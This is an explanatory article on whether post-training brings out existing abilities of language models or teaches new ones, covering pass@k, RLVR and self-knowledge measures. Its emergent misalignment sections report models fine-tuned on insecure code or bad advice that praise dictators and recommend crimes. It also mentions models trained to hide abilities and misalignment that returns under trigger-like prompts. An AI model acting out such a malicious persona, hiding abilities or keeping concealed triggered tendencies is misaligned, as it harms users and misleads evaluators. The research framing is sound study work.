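# Telling Elicitation from New Learning in the Post-Training of Language Models

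## What post-training does, and why people disagree about it

Developers build a chatbot such as ChatGPT in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in trillions of words from the web, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In the second, post-training, they train this model further so that it answers questions, follows instructions, declines some requests and works through problems step by step.

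Researchers call a behavior that appears after post-training elicited if the base model could already produce it, rarely or only after an unusual prompt, and further training made it reliable. They call it taught (some authors say "created") if the base model could not produce it in any practical number of attempts and training gave the model something new. The distinction affects practical decisions. For instance, if a dangerous skill is already present in a base model, outsiders may be able to bring it out with very little work.

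### How a model turns probabilities into text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Because this process, called sampling, is random, the same prompt can yield a different response each time.

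The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any particular long response is very improbable. The total probability of all responses of a kind, such as all correct solutions to a math problem, is what matters in practice. If that total is 1 in 200, a user who asks once almost certainly won't see a correct solution, while a tester who samples a thousand times will see about five.

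In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained many openly released models, compares how a base model and a post-trained model respond to the same prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, from Meta, continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, John McCain, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, the post-trained model, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped. Only the second response works as an answer, but both contain the fact, so hardly anyone would claim that post-training taught the model who was president.

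### Three kinds of post-training

Lambert divides post-training into three methods, and each changes the probabilities in its own way.

The first method is fine-tuning on demonstrations, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and training raises the probability of each token in the good response given the tokens before it. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the total probability of the alternatives falls. The model learns by imitation, so how much the method can add depends on the source of the demonstrations. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the same training objective applies to answers from human writers, output from a stronger model and solutions found by a search program. Some of these contain much that the base model would never have written.

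Preference training works on whole responses. People, or other models, compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts which response the judges preferred. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty, weighted by a number β, discourages the model from drifting far from the reference model, which is the model as it was when this training began. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model.

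Li and Liu write out the distribution that this objective would reach if training solved it perfectly:

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the reference model's probability for response y to prompt x, R is the reward, and Z rescales the total to one. Training multiplies the probabilities that the reference model already assigns. Suppose that a good response is a thousand times rarer than a bad one and earns one more point of reward. With β at 0.2, its probability relative to the bad one grows by a factor of about 150, so it remains the less common of the two. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the good response becomes about 22 times more common than the bad one. Someone looking only at typical responses would think that a new behavior had appeared between the two settings, when only the weighting had changed.

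The third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response. For a math problem it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. Tülu 3 gave the method its name in 2024 and DeepSeek R1 made it popular in 2025. Its weakness is that training can reinforce only what the model samples. If none of the attempts is correct, they all earn zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

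### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, an early and much-quoted view of what post-training does. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that turning the model into an assistant, which they call alignment, teaches it only which formats to use when it interacts with users. They inferred that a small set of examples should be enough for alignment, and supported this with a model fine-tuned on just 1,000.

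The superficial alignment hypothesis is now dated. It predates RLVR and was proposed with chat assistants in mind, when much of the open work on post-training concerned tone and format. Its wording was also unclear. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) observe that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so supporters could cite three different facts as evidence: that a few examples suffice to adapt a model, that only a few parameters need to change, or that a careful prompt sometimes works without any training. Critics took the hypothesis to predict that performance should level off after very little training. They showed that on many tasks it keeps rising, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the disputed words with two numbers: the length of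 the program needed to adapt the model and the score the adapted model must reach.

### Lambert's view: elicitation, but not superficial

Lambert kept half of the hypothesis in his 2025 Interconnects post, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. His "elicitation interpretation" is that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviors the base model already has. He compares post-training to Formula 1, where a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine, then gains more from a season of work on aerodynamics than it did from changing the chassis.

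His example of such a gain is OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers released a second version with new post-training on essentially the same base, and the model's average score on a set of benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. This shows how much post-training can matter, but it is weaker evidence of elicitation, because a method that taught new skills would also have raised the average.

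Comparing the amounts of training data gives better evidence. Developers once tried to improve models at math with enormous sets of demonstrations, up to 14.3 million in one case that Interconnects cites, and most of the benefit came early in training. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems then produced much better results. Lambert reasons that the ability must have been latent if so little material was enough. The inference is plausible but loose, because the number of problems leaves out the many attempts the model makes at each one, and every checked attempt supplies some information.

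He rejects the word "superficial" for a different reason. Training a base model with reinforcement learning on math problems alone can produce a model that writes out long chains of reasoning and scores higher on a range of reasoning tests, which goes well beyond a change of format. He also grants that post-training can teach new skills. But he says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and he thinks it is often safer to assume that the model learned it in pretraining. That is a sensible default, but it assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

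Lambert has since narrowed the claim. In the current web version of his book, he expects the elicitation theory to hold only for lighter post-training, the kind that specializes a model. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours on the reinforcement learning for R1, roughly 5% of the GPU-hours used to pretrain the underlying model, and by 2026 single experiments in this area could use 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Lambert's March 2026 slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, leave open whether reinforcement learning at large scale elicits more from the base model or teaches new abilities.

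### The case that reinforcement learning creates abilities

The argument that post-training creates new abilities starts from the fact that checking a solution is often easier than writing one. A model that tries many approaches against a reliable checker may therefore find strategies that no person demonstrated.

The experiments behind this view mostly concern combinations of skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a study by Yuan and colleagues, who first trained models on individual functions such as f and g but withheld the composition f(g(x)). After reinforcement learning, the models could compute the composition and could also compose functions in new settings. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target. After training with reinforcement learning alone,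 the models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using expression structures absent from training. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. On chains of three, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 74%, against 46% for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning.

There is also evidence on the other side. Qu reports Yue and colleagues' finding that base models often catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) looked directly for new strategies. They used arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled symbols so that a small model (Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters) could not rely on ordinary arithmetic, and taught it one or both of two methods through demonstrations. Working forward suits problems that ask for a result,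 and working backward suits problems that ask for an unknown starting value. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, models with both methods reached at least 95% because they learned which method fits which problem, while models with only one method stalled at about 50 to 60%. No run produced a method that the demonstrations had not contained. These were short runs on a small model, with a penalty for moving away from the reference, so they are limited evidence about a training run that lasts for months.

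Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a model can compute f and g separately, and training teaches it to compute f(g(x)). Some would say that training only combined skills the model already had, while others would call the result a new ability. Krishnamurthy and colleagues take the first view and classify composition as an improvement of existing strategies. Qu argues that the question cannot be answered without knowing whether the base model can carry out the separate steps and whether it ever samples a complete solution. In Qu's tests on three small models, reinforcement learning could fail even when a model performed every step reliably, because the model never sampled a complete solution that could be rewarded. Adding a modest number of worked compositions fixed this. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but they credit what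 accompanies the reward, such as search, tools or interaction with an environment, which lets the system reach solutions that ordinary sampling would miss.

### Why a better score does not settle it

*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Suppose these were one model before and after post-training. Its wrong answers would have fallen by almost two thirds, but would it have learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge?

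It has not simply picked up a habit of declining at random. Random refusals at that rate would have cut correct answers to about 12%, so the refusals follow something. There are at least three candidates:

- They may follow the look of the question. Obscure questions are hard for everybody, and a model can learn to decline them without any access to what it can itself recall. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study that trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, already carries a warning to this effect.
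- The base model may already have had an internal signal that separates familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, which post-training merely connected to the words "I don't know". The experiments in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) point this way. The researchers found such signals with a tool that they had trained on the base model, and by adjusting the signals they could make the chat version refuse questions about people it had facts on, or invent facts about people it did not.
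- Post-training may have built the signal.

The error rate falls in all three cases. In the first, the model has no self-knowledge. The second is elicitation, and the third is teaching.

A better measure removes some of the ambiguity. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put each question to a model twice, in separate conversations, once for the answer and once to ask whether the model knows it. They then compute

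d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model says yes on questions it gets right, the false alarm rate is how often it says yes on questions it gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. A model that says yes to everything, or yes and no at random, has a d′ of zero. Gemini 3 Flash said yes 96% of the time, and its yes or no matched its performance on 91% of questions, mainly because it got most questions right, but its d′ was 0.68. Qwen2.5 3B, a far weaker model, matched its performance on 70% of questions after special tuning, which raised its d′ from 0.29 to 1.02.

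So the tuned model does discriminate better, but it is still unclear where that ability came from. Before the tuning, the models' confidence scores were already a weak signal of correctness. The 3B model gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The experiment can't show whether this signal came from pretraining or from earlier post-training, because the starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

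A test that distinguishes elicitation from teaching therefore needs a reference model, whose abilities count as the starting point. It also needs a budget that limits attempts, examples or computing time. Without a budget, "the base model could already do this" is trivially true, because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability above zero. Finally, the test needs a measure that responds to the ability in question and not to a habit that raises the score. For the chatbot, a tester might use the base model as the reference, allow a prompt with twenty worked examples, and measure d′. If the base model matches the post-trained one, post-training elicited the discrimination. If it falls well short, the evidence favors teaching, though a prompt with two hundred examples might change the result.

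## Stating the claim: ability or tendency, compared with what, within what budget

Almost no experiment can refute the claim that post-training only brings out what the base model already had, because a defender can always ask for another prompt, more attempts or a little fine-tuning. To be refutable, the claim must specify a reference model, a budget, the prompt and sampling settings, and the unit, meaning what the model supposedly had. Li and Liu similarly define their notion of reach relative to a base model, a decoding method, an evaluation signal and a compute budget.

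An example of a testable claim is "With four worked examples in the prompt and 256 attempts per problem, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B solves at least 60% of these 500 problems." It would be false if the model solved only 45% of them.

### Ability and tendency

The unit can be a single output, a skill or a tendency. Single outputs rarely help, because any particular long response is too improbable for a tester to expect it. A skill covers every output that does the job, such as all correct proofs of a theorem. A tendency is a rate: how often the model behaves in some way on the prompts that people ordinarily send. In symbols,

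ability = max over c in C of P(behavior | c)

tendency = average over x in D of P(behavior | x)

Here C is the set of prompts and other aids that the budget allows, and D is a sample of ordinary use. An ability is the best case over C, and a tendency is the average over D. C must leave out prompts that contain the answer, or every model that can copy text would count as having every ability.

A model can have an ability it rarely shows. A chat model that usually declines a question may still be able to answer it, as with the refusals that researchers induced in *Do I Know This Entity?*. Developers can also deliberately train a model to hide an ability.

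*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) separates ability from tendency using a trivial behavior, putting the final answer in a box. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on math solutions with boxed answers, then asked it for gift advice, facts and technical instructions. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When every training response opened with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. A neutral opening sentence that didn't mention boxes gave 62.5%, which they could not explain. All three models had trained on boxed math answers, so their ability to box an answer hardly differed, but their tendency to do so differed by up to a factor of nine.

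Raising the rate of a behavior from 1% to 95% counts as elicitation, since the model could already produce it. So "post-training only elicits" can be true of every skill a model has and still leave open whether the model will lie, flatter or refuse. For example, a base model trained on the web can write both an honest answer and a scam. Training it to usually write the scam adds no skill, but it would matter a great deal to users.

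Papers slide from one kind of claim to the other in at least four ways:

- They report a higher first-attempt score and call it a new ability. Li and Liu object that a better score shows only that the model now tends to do something different, and that a claim about what it can reach needs more evidence.
- They find a good answer among hundreds of samples from the base model and conclude that training changed little. A user who asks once gets a typical answer, and training may have changed that completely.
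- They start with skills and end with conduct. The superficial alignment hypothesis begins with knowledge and capabilities and concludes that alignment teaches formats, but whether a model deceives its user is a matter of neither.
- They push a model's internal activity in some direction, get a behavior, and credit the model with the trait. The experiment shows that the model can behave that way when pushed.

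### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a case where this distinction matters a lot. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. When they then asked it open questions unrelated to code, some of its answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on a narrow kind of bad output changes a model's conduct on unrelated subjects.

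A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that 20% of samples were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. The rate also depends on the model, and *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts it at about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

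Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code.

Later work found the effect with training data other than code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports it after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment rates of 17 to 35% in four open models trained on subtly harmful advice, and below 0.5% in the same models trained on good advice from the same fields.

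The car advice did not mention bank robbery. Either training on this narrow data taught the model to be broadly malicious, or the model could already play a malicious character and the training made it more likely to do so.

### Evidence that the model could already play the part

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, on the activity of the GPT-4o base model. They looked for features that became more active after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice, then turned each one up or down. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in web text responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

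Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers in a narrow field. A reward is a single number per answer, so it carries much less information than a written demonstration. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Nadaf looked for the character before any harmful training. The experiment ran the same response through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful, and recorded the difference in internal activity. The differences from four unrelated fields overlapped heavily. Adding the shared directions to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Removing them throughout training on bad data cut misalignment from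 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. The removal result is weaker evidence than it looks, because removal also wiped out the narrow behavior that the data would otherwise have instilled, and a model that learned nothing from the data would show the same drop in misalignment.

Other evidence also suggests that the data did not require the broad change. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, researchers added a penalty for changing the model's behavior outside medicine, and got a model that gave bad medical advice but did not answer general questions in a misaligned way. Their conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, reports that the broad solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. If both solutions fit the examples, the breadth must come from the model and the way it learns. Experts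 in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment.

### Evidence that the narrow data taught something

The unmodified Qwen model in Nadaf's study gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, so it showed no tendency to give them, though it may have been able to. The form of the training data also matters. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the misaligned features and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did.

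In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) caused broad misalignment with human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, which gives reason to doubt that machine-written text is the cause. The question-and-answer form seems the likelier cause, since it trains the voice in which the assistant replies, but neither experiment isolates its effect.

In the chemistry experiment, the most downvoted answers did more damage, but even the most upvoted ones did some. This fits a third explanation, forgetting, in which any further fine-tuning may wear away earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice misaligned it about as much as the ordinary version, so lost refusals can't be the full explanation. But the model may lose something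 else. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up post from December 2025, reports that training on bad advice also weakens features tied to the helpful assistant. Restoring the most affected feature brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested.

Some researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as the headline rates suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that both misalignment and its reversal are sensitive to surface properties of the data, such as response length. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), rates change substantially when the same outputs are scored with different judges or thresholds. Nadaf also could not reproduce the security-course contrast in graded answers. Models trained on plain insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on the course version gave 4.5 to 8.0%.

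Even with these doubts, there is good evidence that the models could already produce malicious answers. Wang and colleagues found the relevant features in a base model, and two groups induced the behavior without any harmful fine-tuning. But the models did not answer this way before the narrow training and often did afterwards, so the training changed how they behave by default. "Elicited" is the right word for the ability, though that is no reason to worry less about the changed tendency.

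### Which model is the reference

Whether emergent misalignment counts as elicitation or new learning also depends on what the model is compared with. The rates below come from different models and graders, so they show only how the description changes with the comparison.

| Reference | Its conduct before the narrow training | How the narrow training then looks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Qwen, ordinary prompts (Nadaf) | 0 of 400 answers misaligned | It created a tendency |
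| The same model with persona directions added (Nadaf) | Up to 45.4% misaligned | It elicited a behavior within reach |
| GPT-4o without safety training (Wang and colleagues) | 7% misaligned, in a few narrow areas | It broadened an existing fault |
| Pretrained model (Zhang and colleagues) | Scores resemble the misaligned model's only weakly | It did more than undo post-training |

The last row is based on a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who scored pretrained and misaligned models on the same questions and correlated the scores. On their two larger question sets, the average correlation was about 0.3, so the pretrained model's score accounts for roughly 9% of the variation between questions in the misaligned model's score. If narrow training had only removed the assistant behavior and exposed the pretrained model underneath, the correlation should have been much higher.

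Studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards need the same care. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether such training lets a model solve problems that its starting model could not solve in many attempts. For math, they started from pretrained models. For code, they followed the usual practice of starting from models with earlier post-training, because reinforcement learning on a pretrained model tends to be unstable and less effective there. One coding model, DeepCoder-14B, started from a Qwen model already trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, a much stronger reasoner.

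If DeepCoder solved nothing its starting model could not, that would show that reinforcement learning added no new solutions to a model that had already learned from R1. Post-training as a whole could still have added something to the pretrained Qwen, since Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model can bring in new reasoning patterns. The same distinction applies to the modular arithmetic experiments of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, where earlier demonstrations taught the methods and reinforcement learning then selected between them.

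### How a prompt can hide an ability

Failing a test may be due more to the question than to a lack of ability. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrow the idea of a task demand from developmental psychology. A task demand is a difficulty in a test that is unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a young child may fail a reasoning test because they don't understand the question.

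One study tested the grammar of 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in two ways. The first test checked whether a model gave a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The second showed the model both sentences and asked it to reply with the number of the more grammatical one, which also requires the model to understand an instruction and follow a reply format. Models generally did better when their probabilities were compared, and two families, Pythia and OLMo, barely beat chance when asked to choose.

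Across four kinds of task, the gap between easy and demanding formats tended to shrink as models grew, and the trend was statistically significant for three of them. During training, OLMo 7B also showed its abilities earlier on less demanding tests. Hu and Frank used a single prompt for each question-style test, so a better prompt might have narrowed some gaps.

They compared small and large models, not models before and after post-training, but the lesson probably applies to post-training too. Post-training gives a model practice in following instructions and formats, so a test phrased as an instruction will handicap the base model more and make elicitation look like new learning. Less demanding tests have the opposite risk, because a model choosing between two answers is right half the time by chance, and recognizing a correct answer is easier than writing one.

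Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, to keep the comparison equal. The base models often produced unformatted or nonsensical responses, but they still solved hard problems given enough attempts. The prompt held the base models back, which strengthens the conclusion that they catch up. If they had fallen short, the prompt could have been the reason.

A tester can also wrongly conclude that a tendency is gone if the test prompts don't bring it out. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good assistant behavior. Afterward, only 0.1% of its answers to the standard questions were still misaligned, but misaligned answers returned at a low rate when the prompt resembled the insecure-code training data.

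### Sampling settings and the budget

Sampling settings can prevent a model from ever producing a behavior. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. A temperature T raises the ratio between any two token probabilities to the power 1/T, so at 0.6 a token that was 100 times rarer than another becomes about 2,150 times rarer. Top-p then keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If a rare solution depends on a discarded token, no number of attempts will produce it. Zhang and colleagues left both settings at 1 to sample from the model's whole distribution. Researchers making claims about what a model can do should use the same settings or explain why they didn't.

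The budget limits the attempts, worked examples, training runs and access the tester may use. Nadaf's 45.4% depended on editing the model's internal activity, so it is within budget for anyone who has the weights but not for someone using a chat website.

The number of attempts also limits what a tester can rule out. If the true rate of misaligned answers were 0.75%, 400 independent answers would include no misaligned ones about one time in twenty. Nadaf's 400 answers were 50 responses to each of eight questions, so they were not fully independent, and a rate somewhat above 0.75% remains possible.

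For emergent misalignment, a tester could check two claims separately. The claim about ability might be that, given a one-paragraph prompt casting the speaker as a villain and 100 samples per question at temperature 1, the pretrained model gives a misaligned answer to at least 40 of the 48 questions. The claim about tendency might be that, given the same questions in a plain question-and-answer layout, fewer than 1% of the pretrained model's answers are misaligned. If both are true, fine-tuning turned a character the model could already play into its default. If the villain prompt worked on only five questions, the case that fine-tuning taught the model something new would be much stronger.

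## Comparing what two models solve in many attempts (pass@k)

The simplest way to test whether a model could already solve a problem is to let it try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 is the share the model would solve if it had 256 attempts at each problem and a reliable checker picked out any correct answer. If only the post-trained model solves a problem within k attempts, training may have taught it something new, whereas a problem that the model also solves before post-training suggests elicitation.

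### The procedure

A tester gives each problem to the reference model n times, with the same prompt and sampling settings, and a program marks the answers. If c of the n answers are correct, the estimate for any k up to n is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. The tester averages the result over all problems, does the same for the trained model, and plots both curves against k.

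If a model solves a problem in 3 of 256 attempts, its pass@1 is 1.2%, its pass@64 is 58%, and its pass@256 is 100%. Treating 3/256 as the true success rate p and computing 1 − (1 − p)^k gives only 53% at k = 64, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

The formula uses the same n answers for every k, so the curve is much more precise at small k than at large k. With n = 256, all 256 answers contribute to the estimate at k = 1, but at k = 256 each problem counts only as solved or unsolved, and one lucky answer can change it from unsolved to solved. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k on each curve, which was 128, 256 or 1,024. On a set of 30 problems, one lucky answer can then move the last point by 3.3 percentage points.

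The tester should also list which problems each model solved. An average can hide a great deal, as an invented example shows.

### How crossing curves can mislead

Imagine 100 problems. On each attempt, the base model solves 60 of them with probability 0.5 each, another 35 with probability 0.01 each, and the last 5 with probability 0.000001 each. After reinforcement learning, the model solves 75 of the first 95 with probability 0.9 each and never solves the other 20. It solves the last 5 with probability 0.3 each.

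| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 69% |
| 16 | 65% | 80% |
| 85 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% |

The base model would have needed about a million attempts to solve each of the last five problems, and the trained model needs three or four. The averages hide this gain because the trained model also lost 20 problems. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that training made the model more reliable and reduced its coverage without teaching it anything new.

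A list of the problems that only the trained model solved would show the gain, but it could also include problems the base model can solve. The base model has a 1% success rate on each of the 35 rarely solved problems, so it has a 7.6% chance of failing all 256 attempts at any one of them and will probably miss two or three. If the trained model solves those, they will wrongly count as gains. The tester can fix this by drawing another 2,000 answers from the base model for every problem on the list and removing any that it solves. A problem with a 1% success rate will almost certainly be removed, while each of the five hard ones has only a 0.2% chance of being removed.

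A trained model's lead over the base model can also be misleading, because a lead that holds at 256 attempts may disappear at 4,096. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, but less than a 2% chance of failing all 4,096.

### The crossing curves of Yue and colleagues

For math, Yue and colleagues compared five pretrained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that other teams had trained using RLVR. The six test sets ranged from GSM8K's grade-school word problems to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The team also tested two coding models and a model that reads images. They sampled all models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, without worked examples in the prompt.

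In nearly every test, the trained models were ahead at the first attempt, but the starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, two trained models known for strong results there led by nearly 30% at first, and their base models still overtook them.

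Yue and colleagues also listed the problems that some of the models solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. This is better evidence than the crossing curves because it rules out hidden gains like those in the invented example, though only for 30 problems and one pair of models. In one stretch of LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Sampling the starting model again on that problem would show whether the trained model had learned something or the starting model had missed it by chance.

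From results like these, Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of the trained models was already present in their base models. They support this with a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token t | earlier tokens))

T is the number of tokens in the answer. Low perplexity means that a model gives each token, on average, a high probability. They picked two AIME problems at random, had the base model and the trained model write 16 answers to each, and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's answers had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers, so the base model gives them probabilities as high as it gives its own more probable answers.

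Two problems are a very small sample. More fundamentally, an average over tokens can hide one improbable step. Suppose a 1,000-token answer would have a perplexity of 1.20, except that the solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token raises the perplexity only to about 1.22. The answer would look ordinary by this measure, even though the base model would almost never write it.

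Distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's output, provides a more persuasive contrast. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by R1. The resulting model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's, while a version trained with reinforcement learning lost its lead as k grew. So pass@k can detect new learning from a stronger teacher, which makes its failure to detect any after reinforcement learning more informative.

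### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of answering a given problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. Guessing can therefore raise pass@k when k is large, and this may help a base model that writes careless solutions more than a trained one.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading every solution with a correct answer to the GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of its 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes answer without writing any reasoning. On the hardest of the remaining problems, the base model had a sound solution to 5 of 6 (they left out a seventh as ambiguous) and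 the trained model to 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they show no sign that guessing favored the base model.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They replaced c in the formula with d, the number of answers in which both the result and the reasoning are correct, and called the new measure CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer). The change matters because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one of their examples, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model assumed that the rhombus in a geometry problem was a square, put a point in the wrong place, and still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

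There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1-0528 as the judge. It checked each solution three times, and they report results under a lenient rule (one approval is enough), a majority rule and a strict rule. They compared the Qwen base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning. By ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. By CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on two easier sets, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to its physics problems and free-form answers, because the reinforcement learning used only math problems with whole-number answers.

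This result depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge's instructions count missing steps as errors, and base models often write short solutions, so it may have marked some of them down for brevity and widened the gap. It may also have accepted some bad reasoning, which would have helped the base model more and narrowed the gap. Running the same judge three times does little to correct mistakes it makes every time. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, on difficult problems, and acknowledge that it is fallible. They tested only one pair of models.

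They do explain why a reward for correct answers should improve reasoning. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Let p be the share of answers with sound reasoning, α and β the chances that sound and unsound reasoning give the correct result, and σ the spread of the rewards. In a large group, an answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by σ, averages (1−p)(α−β)/σ for sound reasoning and −p(α−β)/σ for unsound reasoning. Training therefore favors sound reasoning as long as it gives the correct result more often than unsound reasoning does.

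This argument supports elicitation more than teaching, because the formula describes a model that sometimes reasons correctly and learns to do so more often. If p is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reinforce. On this reading, the gap at 1,024 attempts is evidence that sound solutions to some AIME problems were too rare for the base model to find in that many attempts.

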